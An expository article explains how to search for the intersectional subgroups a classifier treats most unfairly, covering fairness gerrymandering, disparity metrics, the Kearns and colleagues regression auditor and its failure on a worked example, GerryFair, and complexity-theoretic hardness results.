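# Finding the intersectional subgroups a classifier treats most unequally: search algorithms and the metrics they support

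## Subgroups, disparity scores and why they cannot all be checked

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two classes. Banks use classifiers to predict who will repay a loan, and employers use them to choose which applicants a recruiter will look at. Researchers in algorithmic fairness study whether a classifier treats groups of people alike, usually by comparing groups on one characteristic at a time, such as women with men or one race with another. A classifier can pass every test of that kind and still treat a subgroup defined by several characteristics badly, such as black women or men over 60 with a disability. In an audit, the classifier stays fixed while the auditor uses rules over protected attributes (characteristics such as sex, race or age) to search for a subgroup on which it violates some measure of fairness.

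The search is difficult because the number of subgroups multiplies as attributes are combined and, less obviously, because which subgroup is the worst depends on the measure of unfairness.

### Scores, decisions and errors

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million job applications screened by one such system, made by the hiring vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model turned their play into a score between 0 and 1. The system labelled applicants who scored above 0.5 "recommend" and those who scored lower "do not recommend", and a human was unlikely to look at applications with the second label.

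Four invented loan applicants are enough to show the error rates. "Positive" here means that the person really does repay.

| Applicant | Truth | Score | Decision at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | repays (positive) | 0.9 | accept |
| B | defaults (negative) | 0.6 | accept |
| C | repays (positive) | 0.4 | reject |
| D | defaults (negative) | 0.2 | reject |

The classifier accepts two of the four, so its rate of positive classification, or selection rate, is 50%. Its false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it labels positive, which is B out of B and D, or 50%. Its false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it labels negative, which is C out of A and C, or 50%. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups, regardless of who would have repaid. Equality of false positive rates compares only the truly negative people in each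 group, so checking it requires the true outcomes. Apart from those outcomes, an auditor needs only the protected attributes and the decisions for either check, not the classifier's other inputs.

### Fair by sex, fair by race

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example of a hidden disparity. In its example population, race (black or white) and sex (male or female) are independent and evenly split, so each of the four combinations holds a quarter of the people. The classifier accepts all black men and white women and rejects everyone else.

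| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who looks only at the margins of this table finds perfect statistical parity, even though the classifier never accepts a black woman. The same happens with false positive rates. If the true outcome is a coin flip independent of race and sex, the rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for black men and 0% for black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and point out that it can happen by accident as well as by design.

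Real disparities usually cancel only in part. The Home Office had Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) test the face-recognition software that police use to search the Police National Database. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. This breakdown by race was already alarming, but it hid a large gap between black men, whose rate was 0.4%, and black women, whose rate was 9.9%.

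In hiring, the evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of automated tools. According to Cen and Alur (2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*), the audits must include figures for race or ethnicity, for sex and for intersectional categories. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) collected 116 of these audits and examined the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Of the audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, and all of these low ratios came from breakdowns by race or by intersection. Gerchick and colleagues count race and intersections together, so this is better evidence against auditing by sex alone than for auditing intersections.

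Averaging across jobs can also hide a disparity. Bommasani and colleagues pooled all pymetrics positions and found selection rates of 52.5% for Black and 58.3% for White applicants, a ratio of about 0.90. When they looked at each position separately, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants. They split the data by job and did not cross race with sex, but the arithmetic is the same as in the table above.

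### What counts as a subgroup

With two attributes, an auditor can check every combination of values, but with more, the auditor has to choose which sets of people to consider. Allowing any set doesn't work because, as Kearns and colleagues note, every imperfect classifier is unfair to the people it gets wrong if the auditor may define that set after the fact. Auditors therefore consider only subgroups that some simple kind of rule can pick out.

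A conjunction joins conditions with "and", as in "sex = female and age over 60". Attributes it does not mention can take any value, so "sex = female" is also a conjunction, with only one condition.

*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2017) allows more kinds of subgroup. Each subgroup has a set of permitted values for every attribute, and a person belongs if all their values are permitted. "Aged 18–24 or 25–34, living in the north or the east, of either sex" is one such subgroup. A plain conjunction cannot express it because it can specify only one age band and one region.

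A halfspace is a rule that includes a person when a weighted sum of their attributes exceeds a threshold. If black and female are coded as 1, and white and male as 0, then "black + female > 1.5" picks out black women. Any conjunction of yes/no conditions can be written as a halfspace, but so can other rules, such as "black + female > 0.5", which picks out everyone who is black, female or both. Kearns and colleagues use halfspaces over 18 protected attributes in their experiments. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, mostly prefer conjunctions because, they argue, an auditor wants to name a single disadvantaged group, and a halfspace may combine parts of several. Conjunctions require numerical attributes such as age to be divided into bands first.

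The choice affects what an audit can find. In the running example, the classifier rejects black women and white men and accepts everyone else. No conjunction covers exactly those two groups. Lists of permitted values don't either, since allowing both races and both sexes includes everyone. A halfspace also fails, because the two groups are at opposite corners of a square and no straight line can separate them from the other two corners. An audit using any of these rules can report black women or white men, but it can't report the whole rejected half of the population as one subgroup.

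### Counting the candidates

For $d$ yes/no attributes there are $3^d$ conjunctions, because each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored. Race and sex give nine: four combinations, four groups defined by a single attribute, and the whole population. Some works count fewer subgroups. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025), for example, counts $2^q$ for $q$ attributes, which includes only the subgroups where every attribute has a fixed value.

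Lists of permitted values grow faster once attributes have more than two values. An attribute with $k$ values has $2^k - 1$ non-empty lists, and the choices multiply across attributes:

$$\prod_{m=1}^{M} \left(2^{k_m} - 1\right)$$

Four attributes with five values each therefore give $31^4 = 923{,}521$ subgroups, which Zhang and Neill round to a million. A fifth such attribute raises the number to about 29 million. Plain conjunctions over the same four attributes give only $6^4 = 1{,}296$ subgroups, because each attribute is either fixed to one of its five values or ignored. For yes/no attributes the two counts are equal, since $2^2 - 1 = 2 + 1 = 3$.

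Halfspaces are harder to count because the weights can be any real numbers, but many weightings select the same people. Two yes/no attributes give 14 different halfspaces, three give 104 and four give 1,882, compared with 9, 27 and 81 conjunctions.

Němeček and colleagues counted the conjunctions in five US census datasets for California. The dataset with four protected attributes has 1,229, while the one with twelve has 56,008,799, about 400 times as many as the 138,554 people it covers.

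A computer that checks a million subgroups a second would get through the 56 million in about a minute, so brute force still works there. It would take an hour with 20 yes/no attributes, six and a half years with 30, and about 385,000 years with 40. Ten attributes with five values each would take 26 years if the auditor allows lists of values. A cleverer algorithm can skip most of the candidates, but no known algorithm is fast on every dataset.

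The data also contain too few people to cover every subgroup, which faster computers would not fix. Twenty yes/no attributes have about a million possible combinations, more than seven for each person in that census dataset, so most combinations match no one and many of the others match only one or two people.

### Which subgroup is the worst?

The gap of a subgroup is the value of a metric in the subgroup minus its value in the whole population. For black women in the running example the gap in acceptance is 0 − 0.5, or 50 percentage points below the average. The weighted gap multiplies the size of the gap by the subgroup's share of the population: ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125. Kearns and colleagues build their definition of fairness on this product. A classifier $D$ meets their version of statistical parity at level $\gamma$ if every subgroup $g$ in the chosen class satisfies

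$$\Pr[g] \cdot \bigl|\Pr[D = 1] - \Pr[D = 1 \mid g]\bigr| \le \gamma$$

For false positive rates the gap is in the false positive rate, and the weight is the share of the population that belongs to $g$ and is truly negative. (Using the share among truly negative people instead changes every weighted gap by the same factor, so the order of the subgroups stays as it was.)

The gap and the weighted gap can rank subgroups in opposite orders, because the gap measures how strongly a disparity affects each member of a subgroup, while the weighted gap also accounts for how many members there are. For example, one subgroup might make up 1% of the population and have a gap of 50 points, while another makes up 30% and has a gap of 5 points. The small subgroup's gap is ten times as large, but its weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, a third of the large subgroup's 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. Among 100,000 applicants,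 these weighted gaps correspond to 500 and 1,500 people who would have received a different decision at the average rate.

Neither the gap nor the weighted gap is safe to use alone. Ranking by gap pushes tiny groups to the top, since a subgroup of one person has an acceptance rate of either 0 or 100%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) notes that in very fine subgroups, the statistical uncertainty of a disparity exceeds the disparity itself. Ranking by weighted gap can overlook small groups. Němeček and colleagues set the limit $\gamma$ at 0.01 for most of their experiments in training fair classifiers, and a subgroup with 1% of the population cannot breach that limit, however the classifier treats it. They concede that neglecting small groups is a real inadequacy, but see merit in evaluating every subgroup that the data allow. New York's rules make a similar but blunter compromise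 by letting auditors leave out groups below 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants often went unreported for that reason.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025), a tool for finding subgroups on which a classifier does unusually well or badly, multiplies the gap by the subgroup's size raised to a power $\alpha$ that the user picks. At $\alpha = 0$ size has no influence, at $\alpha = 1$ the ranking is that of the weighted gap, and values in between give size partial influence. The two subgroups above switch order at an $\alpha$ of about 0.68. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one value over another, so an auditor who reports "the worst subgroup" has already made a judgement about how much size should count.

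Ranking subgroups by ratio gives yet another order. Selection rates of 50% and 40% differ by 10 points and give an impact ratio of 0.8, which is exactly the regulators' threshold. The false positive rates for black women and black men in the British police test differ by slightly less, 9.5 points, but one is about 25 times the other.

### AUROC

Unlike all the rates so far, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, but the definition by pairs is easier to compute by hand.

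The four loan applicants form four pairs of one positive and one negative. A (0.9) outranks both B (0.6) and D (0.2). C (0.4) outranks D but not B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. If B's score were also 0.4, B and C would tie, their pair would count as half, and the AUROC would be 3.5/4 = 0.875. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

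AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so groups with equal AUROCs can receive very unequal decisions. Suppose a second group of four has scores that are all 0.15 lower, at 0.75, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.05. Its AUROC is also 0.75. At the threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier accepts one person from this group and two from the first, and the false positive rate is zero instead of 50%. An audit by AUROC would therefore miss a large difference in selection rate.

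The gap is defined the same way for AUROC, as the subgroup's AUROC minus that of the whole population. (Siegl and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a high score marks a badly served subgroup.) If B and C are the only two applicants from rural areas, the rural AUROC is 0, because the single pair is in the wrong order, and the gap is −0.75. If A and C are the only two women, the AUROC for women is undefined, because both repay and there is no negative case to compare them with.

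## Auditing as a learning problem: the method of Kearns and colleagues

Kearns and colleagues turn the audit into the task of predicting the classifier's decision about a person from that person's protected attributes alone. If a simple rule predicts these decisions better than expected, the people it picks out have an unusual acceptance rate, and the rule describes that subgroup. This avoids listing subgroups one by one, because many machine learning algorithms can find a good one without trying every rule.

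### The two definitions

Statistical parity subgroup fairness, as before, limits the weighted gap in acceptance to $\gamma$ for every subgroup in the chosen class. False positive subgroup fairness has the same form, but counts only truly negative people. Let $y$ be a person's true outcome (1 for positive, 0 for negative), $D$ the classifier's decision (1 for accept) and $g$ a rule that equals 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else. The condition is then

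$$\Pr[g=1,\,y=0]\cdot\bigl|\Pr[D=1\mid y=0]-\Pr[D=1\mid g=1,\,y=0]\bigr|\le\gamma$$

Kearns and colleagues use the term "certificate of unfairness" for a subgroup that breaks the limit. Anyone with the data can confirm a certificate by computing that subgroup's share and gap. A verdict of "fair" can't be checked as quickly, because it covers every subgroup in the class.

### From unfairness to prediction

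In the running example, where the classifier accepts only black men and white women, the weighted gap for black women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. This subgroup corresponds to the prediction that the classifier rejects black women and accepts everyone else. The prediction is wrong only about white men, so its accuracy is 75%, which is 25 percentage points better than a coin flip. This improvement is exactly twice the weighted gap, and the same relation holds for every subgroup whenever the classifier accepts half of the population.

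To see why, let $b$ be the overall acceptance rate, $p$ the subgroup's share of the population, and $w$ its weighted gap with a sign, positive if the classifier accepts members more often than average. Predict "accept" for members and "reject" for everyone else. The prediction is right about two sets of people:

- accepted members, who make up $pb + w$ of the population;
- rejected non-members, who make up $1 - p - b + pb + w$.

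Adding the two gives

$$\Pr[D=g] = 1 - p - b + 2pb + 2w$$

When $b = \tfrac12$, the terms with $p$ cancel and the accuracy is $\tfrac12 + 2w$. For black women $w$ is −0.125, so the accuracy is 25%, and the opposite prediction is right 75% of the time. The subgroup with the largest weighted gap is therefore the one whose rule, or its opposite, best predicts the decisions.

Kearns and colleagues prove the link in two lemmas, one for each direction. Write $\neg g$ for the complement of $g$, meaning everyone outside the subgroup. If $b \le \tfrac12$ and $g$ has a weighted gap of $\gamma$, then $g$ or its complement predicts the decisions with an accuracy of at least $b + \gamma$:

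$$\max\{\Pr[D=g],\ \Pr[D=\neg g]\}\ \ge\ b+\gamma$$

Conversely, if $b \ge \tfrac12$ and some rule $f$ predicts the decisions with accuracy at least $b + \gamma$, then $f$ or $\neg f$ has a weighted gap of at least $\gamma/2$. The proof splits the surplus accuracy $\gamma$ into a part from members and a part from non-members, at least one of which must be at least $\gamma/2$. The conditions on $b$ for the two directions are both met only at $b = \tfrac12$, which is why the main theorem relies on that acceptance rate. At that rate, the exact formula shows that the $\gamma/2$ bound cannot be improved, but the accuracy bound of $b + \gamma$ in the other direction could be raised to $b + 2\gamma$.

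The theorem connects auditing to agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule in a given class that predicts labels nearly as well as the best rule in the class, even if that rule is imperfect. Kearns and colleagues use weak agnostic learning, which requires that if some rule in the class beats a coin flip by a certain margin, the algorithm finds one that beats it by a possibly smaller margin. An algorithm that can do this for the classifier's decisions can also audit the classifier, and an auditing algorithm can do weak agnostic learning.

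Because auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, it is also hard in the worst case, even for conjunctions and halfspaces. Theorists are still working on the halfspace version, as in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026). But the equivalence also holds for each dataset separately, so if an ordinary learning algorithm finds the best predictor of the decisions on a particular dataset, it has solved the audit for that dataset.

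### Acceptance rates other than one half

Few real classifiers accept exactly half of the people they assess. Suppose a lender accepts 10% of applicants overall but 40% in a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population. The weighted gap is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Using subgroup membership to predict acceptance gives the correct answer for the 4% of applicants who are accepted members and the 84% who are rejected non-members, for an accuracy of 88%. A rule that selects nobody predicts that every applicant is rejected, which is correct 90% of the time. An algorithm that maximises accuracy would therefore choose the rule that selects nobody and miss the disparity.

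In the accuracy formula, $p$ no longer cancels, but it can be held fixed. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) point out in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* that among subgroups of equal size, accuracy rises with $w$ whatever the acceptance rate. They therefore search one size at a time and keep the best result. For halfspaces over continuous attributes, trying 100 evenly spaced sizes reduces the weighted gap found by at most 0.02. That loss matters when $\gamma$ is 0.01, but a finer grid reduces it.

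Kearns and colleagues instead weight people differently, using cost-sensitive classification. Each person has one cost for being in the subgroup and another for being left out, and the task is to find the rule with the lowest total cost. Only the difference between a person's two costs matters, since adding the same amount to both changes every rule's total equally. The auditor can therefore set the cost of leaving anyone out to zero.

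The cost of including someone comes from writing the weighted gap as a sum over the $n$ people in the data. For a subgroup that the classifier accepts less often than average,

$$p\,\bigl(b-\Pr[D=1\mid g=1]\bigr)=\frac1n\sum_{i\in g}(b-D_i)$$

Each member adds $b$ if rejected and $b - 1$ if accepted. The auditor wants this sum to be as large as possible, so it reverses the sign and charges

$$c_i=\frac{D_i-b}{n}$$

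for including person $i$. A rule's total cost is then minus its weighted gap, and the cheapest rule picks out the subgroup with the largest shortfall in acceptance. To find the subgroup with the largest excess, the auditor flips the sign of every cost and solves a second problem. It reports whichever of the two subgroups has the larger weighted gap.

These costs fix the problem in the lender example. In the search for high acceptance, including an accepted applicant adds $0.9/n$ to a rule's score and including a rejected one subtracts $0.1/n$. The favoured subgroup scores 0.04 × 0.9 − 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is its weighted gap, while the empty rule scores 0.

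For the running example, let one person stand for each quarter of the population, so $n = 4$ and $b = 0.5$.

| Person | Decision | Cost of inclusion, search for low acceptance | Cost of inclusion, search for high acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man | accept | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Black woman | reject | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| White man | reject | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| White woman | accept | +0.125 | −0.125 |

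In the search for low acceptance, "black" has a cost of 0.125 − 0.125 = 0, as do "white", "male" and "female". Black women alone have a cost of −0.125, which matches the weighted gap of 0.125 in size, and white men have the same cost. Selecting both groups would give a cost of −0.25, but no conjunction or halfspace can select exactly those two. In the search for high acceptance, black men and white women tie at −0.125.

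With halfspaces, one of the two searches would be enough, because a subgroup and its complement always have equal weighted gaps in opposite directions, and the complement of a halfspace is also a halfspace. With conjunctions, the auditor needs both searches, because the complement of a conjunction such as "black women" is "anyone except black women", which is not a conjunction.

### False positive rates

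To audit false positive rates, the auditor drops everyone with a positive outcome and runs the statistical parity audit on the rest. Němeček and colleagues give an identity for this, in which the weighted gap in false positive rates equals the share of people in the population with a negative outcome times the weighted statistical parity gap among them.

Truly positive people have zero cost whether or not the subgroup includes them. Including a truly negative person has a cost of $(D_i - F)/n$, where $F$ is the overall false positive rate and $n$ still counts everyone. If outcomes in the running example are coin flips, black women with a negative outcome make up an eighth of the population, and their false positive rate is 0, compared with 50% overall. The weighted gap is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625, half the figure for statistical parity. For false negative rates, the auditor keeps the truly positive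 people instead.

The algorithm is just as easy to run, but the data it needs are harder to get. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have defaulted, so it can't calculate a false positive rate from its own records.

### The auditor in practice

So far the method assumes a solver that always finds the cheapest rule. Kearns and colleagues call it an oracle, and no fast one is known for halfspaces in general. Their code uses linear regression instead, in three steps:

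1. Compute each person's cost of being included and cost of being left out.
2. Fit one linear regression that predicts the first cost from the protected attributes and another that predicts the second.
3. Include a person if the predicted cost of including them is lower than the predicted cost of leaving them out.

Leaving a person out always has zero cost, so the auditor in effect includes everyone whose predicted cost of inclusion is negative. The prediction is a weighted sum of attributes plus a constant, so the subgroup is a halfspace. Linear regression is also very fast, even with many attributes.

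However, linear regression minimises the squared error of the predicted costs, whereas the audit needs a halfspace with the lowest total of actual costs, and these two problems can have different answers. Hsu and colleagues object that substituting regression comes with no guarantee, even in principle.

### A check on the running example

The running example is small enough to work through by hand, and the calculation below uses exact arithmetic rather than the published code. It regresses the costs for the low-acceptance search on two attributes, black and female, each coded 0 or 1.

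The average cost is zero among black people, because +0.125 and −0.125 cancel. It is also zero among white people, men and women. Race and sex are independent here, so each attribute's slope is the difference between its two averages, which is zero. The overall average is zero too, so the constant is zero. The regression therefore predicts a cost of zero for all four people.

Including someone and leaving them out now have the same predicted cost, so the outcome depends on how the program breaks ties. It selects either nobody or everybody, and both have a weighted gap of zero. The other search, with the signs flipped, also finds a gap of zero. The auditor therefore reports that the classifier is perfectly fair. The regression misses the subgroup of black women, which has a weighted gap of 0.125, even though the class of subgroups includes it as the halfspace "black + female > 1.5".

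A real sample would rarely balance so exactly, but small imbalances usually don't help the auditor. Suppose a sample of 100 people has 26 black men, 27 black women, 23 white men and 24 white women, with the same decisions as before. The slopes are no longer zero, and the auditor now picks out women. The classifier accepts 24 of the 51 women, which gives a weighted gap of 0.015, so it would pass with $\gamma$ at 0.02. The weighted gap for black women is 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.135, nine times as large.

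The failure comes from the position of the regression's dividing line, where the predicted cost is zero. A fitted regression always predicts the average cost, here zero, for an imaginary person with average attributes, so the line passes through that person's position, near the centre of the square whose corners are the four groups. A line there normally leaves two corners on each side, so the auditor selects a whole race or a whole sex.

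A linear regression on separate attributes can represent only the sum of their effects. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) use this limitation to audit language models. They fit an additive regression over six identity attributes and look for intersectional effects in the residuals, the part of the data the regression doesn't explain. In the running example, the entire disparity would be in the residuals.

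Adding a column for "black and female" to the regression would let the auditor find both rejected groups at once in the running example. But 18 attributes have 153 pairs and 816 triples, so this remedy brings back the problem of enumerating combinations. The choice of regression still matters. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) studies a related method, which corrects a model's predicted probabilities by running regressions on its residuals, and finds in simulations that the amount of error removed depends mainly on the auditor's expressive power and on whether the auditor has the relevant group information.

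The running example is also unusually hard, because its disparities cancel completely. When a disparity shows up partly in the figures for each race or each sex, the slopes reflect it, and the regression is more likely to find a bad subgroup. Experiments are needed to show how often it finds the worst one.

### Using the audit in training

Kearns and colleagues wanted to train fair classifiers as well as audit existing ones. They set up a game between a learner, which chooses a classifier, and an auditor, which chooses a subgroup. The learner tries to minimise its error plus a penalty for unfairness to the auditor's subgroups, and the auditor tries to maximise that penalty. At equilibrium, the learner has approximately the lowest error that the fairness limit allows.

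The version they implemented, fictitious play, runs in rounds. The learner trains a classifier that balances error against the penalties for all the subgroups found so far. This too is a cost-sensitive problem, in which the penalties change the cost of accepting each truly negative person. The auditor then looks for the subgroup on which the average of all the classifiers so far is most unfair. If that subgroup's weighted gap is above $\gamma$, the learner must account for it in later rounds. The result is a randomised classifier, which applies a randomly chosen past classifier to each new case.

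Even with perfect solvers, fictitious play is guaranteed to reach the equilibrium only in the limit. Kearns and colleagues also give a version that gets close to it in a bounded number of rounds, but the bound is too large to be of much practical use. For 1,994 records, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 66 billion rounds, each with many calls to the solver.

### Communities and Crime

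Kearns and colleagues tested the method on Communities and Crime, a public dataset of 1,994 US communities with 122 features each. The task is to predict whether a community is among the 30% with the most violent crime. The 18 protected attributes mostly describe racial makeup, such as the percentage of residents or police officers in each racial group. A false positive is a community that the classifier wrongly labels as high-crime.

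Most runs had settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. By varying $\gamma$, the researchers obtained classifiers ranging from an error of 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of 0.21 with no unfairness. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a 25-percentage-point gap in false positive rate for a subgroup whose truly low-crime members make up a tenth of all communities. Labelling every community low-crime has an error of 0.30 and is perfectly fair, since it produces no false positives. Removing all the unfairness that the auditor could detect therefore halved the classifier's advantage over that rule.

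The researchers measured unfairness with the regression auditor, so "no unfairness" means only that the auditor found none. They also computed every figure on the training data, so the results don't show how the classifiers would perform on new communities.

### Four datasets

In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) ran the algorithm on four datasets. They also asked whether such a complex method is necessary, or whether training for fairness on each attribute separately would also make subgroups fair. For comparison, they used an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that equalises false positive rates across single-attribute groups.

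| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Prediction | Did training settle? | Was single-attribute training enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | high violent crime | yes | no |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | passing the bar exam | yes | nearly |
| Student | 396 | 5 | course performance | poorly | no |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | income of $50,000 or more | no | no |

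On three of the four datasets, single-attribute training left considerably more subgroup unfairness than the game did. On the Student data, the game reduced detected unfairness to zero while adding 2 points of error. Single-attribute training got no lower than 0.002 and added more than 3 points. Law School was the exception. Its small number of protected attributes doesn't explain this, since Adult has even fewer and showed a large difference.

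The loss of accuracy was often modest. On the Communities and Crime dataset, the game cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005 while error rose from 0.12 to 0.16.

The regression substitute also appeared to cause problems. On Adult, training was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. In a few cases, single-attribute training produced classifiers slightly better than the game's on both error and subgroup fairness, which could not happen with perfect solvers. Kearns and colleagues attribute both problems to the imperfect solvers. They also acknowledge that the detected unfairness is only a lower bound, because the auditor may be missing greater unfairness.

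To test for this, they ran a brute-force audit alongside the regression auditor on Communities and Crime. They cut the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and black residents, and checked 400 subgroups defined by halfspaces on a grid of weights. At the start, 61% of these subgroups had an unfairness above 0.02, and the highest was 0.028. The first classifier wrongly labelled mostly white communities as high-crime more often than mostly black ones. By round 7 this bias had reversed, and by round 13 it had reversed again. The swings then shrank, and by round 1,301 no subgroup on the grid had an unfairness above 0.0028.

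This is good evidence that training against the regression auditor reduced unfairness and didn't just hide it. But the check covered only two of the 18 attributes, and the grid varied only the weights of each halfspace, not its threshold. It provides little evidence about subgroups that combine many attributes, which can't be checked by brute force.

### The auditor today

The researchers released their code as the Algowatch Project's *GerryFair*, which audits false positive and false negative rates over halfspaces. IBM's fairness toolkit AIF360 includes a version that also lists statistical parity. The toolkit's demonstration notebook, *demo gerryfair.ipynb*, shows how to audit any classifier's predictions without knowing how it works. Users can replace linear regression in the learner with decision trees or other models, but the subgroups remain linear, so a more flexible learner does not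 help an auditor that misses black women in the running example.

By default, AIF360 stops training after 10 rounds, but the experiments needed thousands. It also stops early if the auditor finds no violation above $\gamma$, so if the auditor misses a disparity from the start, training can end almost at once and leave the disparity in place.

Researchers now use GerryFair mostly as a baseline. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, for example, compares its own training method with GerryFair and three others. Later work has kept the definitions more than the regression. Němeček and colleagues keep the weighted gap and still alternate between training and auditing, but they search for the worst subgroup with mixed-integer optimisation. This can take far longer, but it can prove that no worse subgroup exists. They warn that GerryFair may label a classifier fair when a better search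 can show that it isn't.

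## When the search is provably hard and when it is not

The regression auditor is fast but can miss the worst subgroup. Probably no auditor can be both fast and reliable on every dataset. Under assumptions about computational difficulty that they call standard, Kearns and colleagues proved that for conjunctions, halfspaces and polynomial thresholds alike, there are populations on which no algorithm can audit statistical parity or false positive rates in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of attributes.

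A polynomial threshold extends a halfspace by allowing products of attributes in the weighted sum. With black and female coded as 1, the rule "1 − black − female + 2 × black × female > 0.5" selects exactly black women and white men. They are the rejected half of the running example, and no halfspace can select exactly that group.

The obstacle is computation rather than data. Kearns and colleagues note that the auditor can accurately estimate the figures for every combination from a sample that grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

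### Where the hardness comes from

A small construction based on the vertex cover problem shows why searching over conjunctions is hard. Given a map of towns joined by roads, the problem is to find the smallest set of towns that includes at least one end of every road. Vertex cover is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and P would equal NP.

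Now turn the map into a population with one yes/no attribute per town:

- for each town, one accepted person who has every attribute except that town's;
- for each road, one rejected person who has every attribute except those of the two towns at its ends;
- for each road, one more accepted person, who has every attribute.

In the search for the conjunction with the largest excess of acceptances, requiring a town's attribute excludes one accepted person and the rejected people for all of that town's roads. Most of this population is accepted, so excluding a rejected person raises the excess more than excluding an accepted one lowers it. The best conjunction therefore excludes every rejected person and as few accepted people as possible, so the attributes it requires correspond to a smallest set of towns that touches every road. (Requiring someone to lack an attribute doesn't help, because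 it excludes everyone who has them all.) An auditor that always found the best conjunction quickly would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

This argument doesn't rule out an auditor that settles for a fairly bad subgroup, but a stronger result mostly does. Feldman, Gopalan, Khot and Ponnuswami proved in *On Agnostic Learning of Parities, Monomials, and Halfspaces* (2009) that it is NP-hard to find a conjunction that predicts labels even slightly better than a coin flip, even when some conjunction predicts nearly all of them. They proved the same for halfspaces. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) cite this work in *Polynomial Time Auditing of Statistical Subgroup Fairness for Gaussian Data* for the difficulty of weak agnostic learning. Diakonikolas, O'Donnell, Servedio and Wu (2011) proved the corresponding result for polynomial thresholds, but their proof assumes the Unique Games Conjecture,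 an unproved claim that certain constraint puzzles are hard to solve even approximately.

### Which assumptions still stand

The Unique Games Conjecture is no longer an assumption. OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 with a certificate in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, as Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, recounts. The hardness of all three classes now rests on P being different from NP, which is still open. (For auditors that use random samples, the assumption is that randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time either.)

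But OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same month. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with $n$ variables, takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Bounds that rest on it no longer have proofs, although they may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). None of the results above relied on it. It supported more precise claims, such as that trying every set of $k$ points is essentially the best way to find $k$ mutually linked points in a network. A similar argument that an auditor must try every set of $k$ conditions would now need a different assumption.

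The refutation doesn't give auditors a faster tool. Fortnow stresses that the new algorithm doesn't extend to NP problems in general. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

### One population or all of them

The hardness theorem shows only that some populations cannot be audited quickly. Others may be easier, and learning theorists have fast algorithms for learning halfspaces when the data follow a Gaussian distribution. Hsu and colleagues wanted to use these algorithms for auditing, but they saw an obstacle in the link that Kearns and colleagues had proved between auditing and agnostic learning. Hsu and colleagues describe this link as "distribution-free", meaning that it concerns learners that work on every population, whereas Kearns and colleagues call it "distribution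 specific".

Kearns and colleagues are right about the wording. Their theorem fixes any one population and requires the learner to succeed only on that population, with the classifier's decisions as labels. According to the abstract of the earlier version of Hsu and colleagues' paper, the reduction also needs learners that succeed on reweighted data, but no step in the proof requires this.

Hsu and colleagues are right that the theorem guarantees little. It turns a learner that does better than chance into an auditor that finds some unfair subgroup, perhaps one far less unfair than the worst. Boosting, the usual way to strengthen a weak learner, reweights the data, and bell-curve data generally lose their shape when reweighted. Hsu and colleagues' own reduction avoids this weakness by searching one subgroup size at a time. A learner that is nearly optimal at each size gives an auditor that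 is nearly optimal overall, but the reduction covers only halfspaces over continuous attributes.

### Auditing Gaussian data

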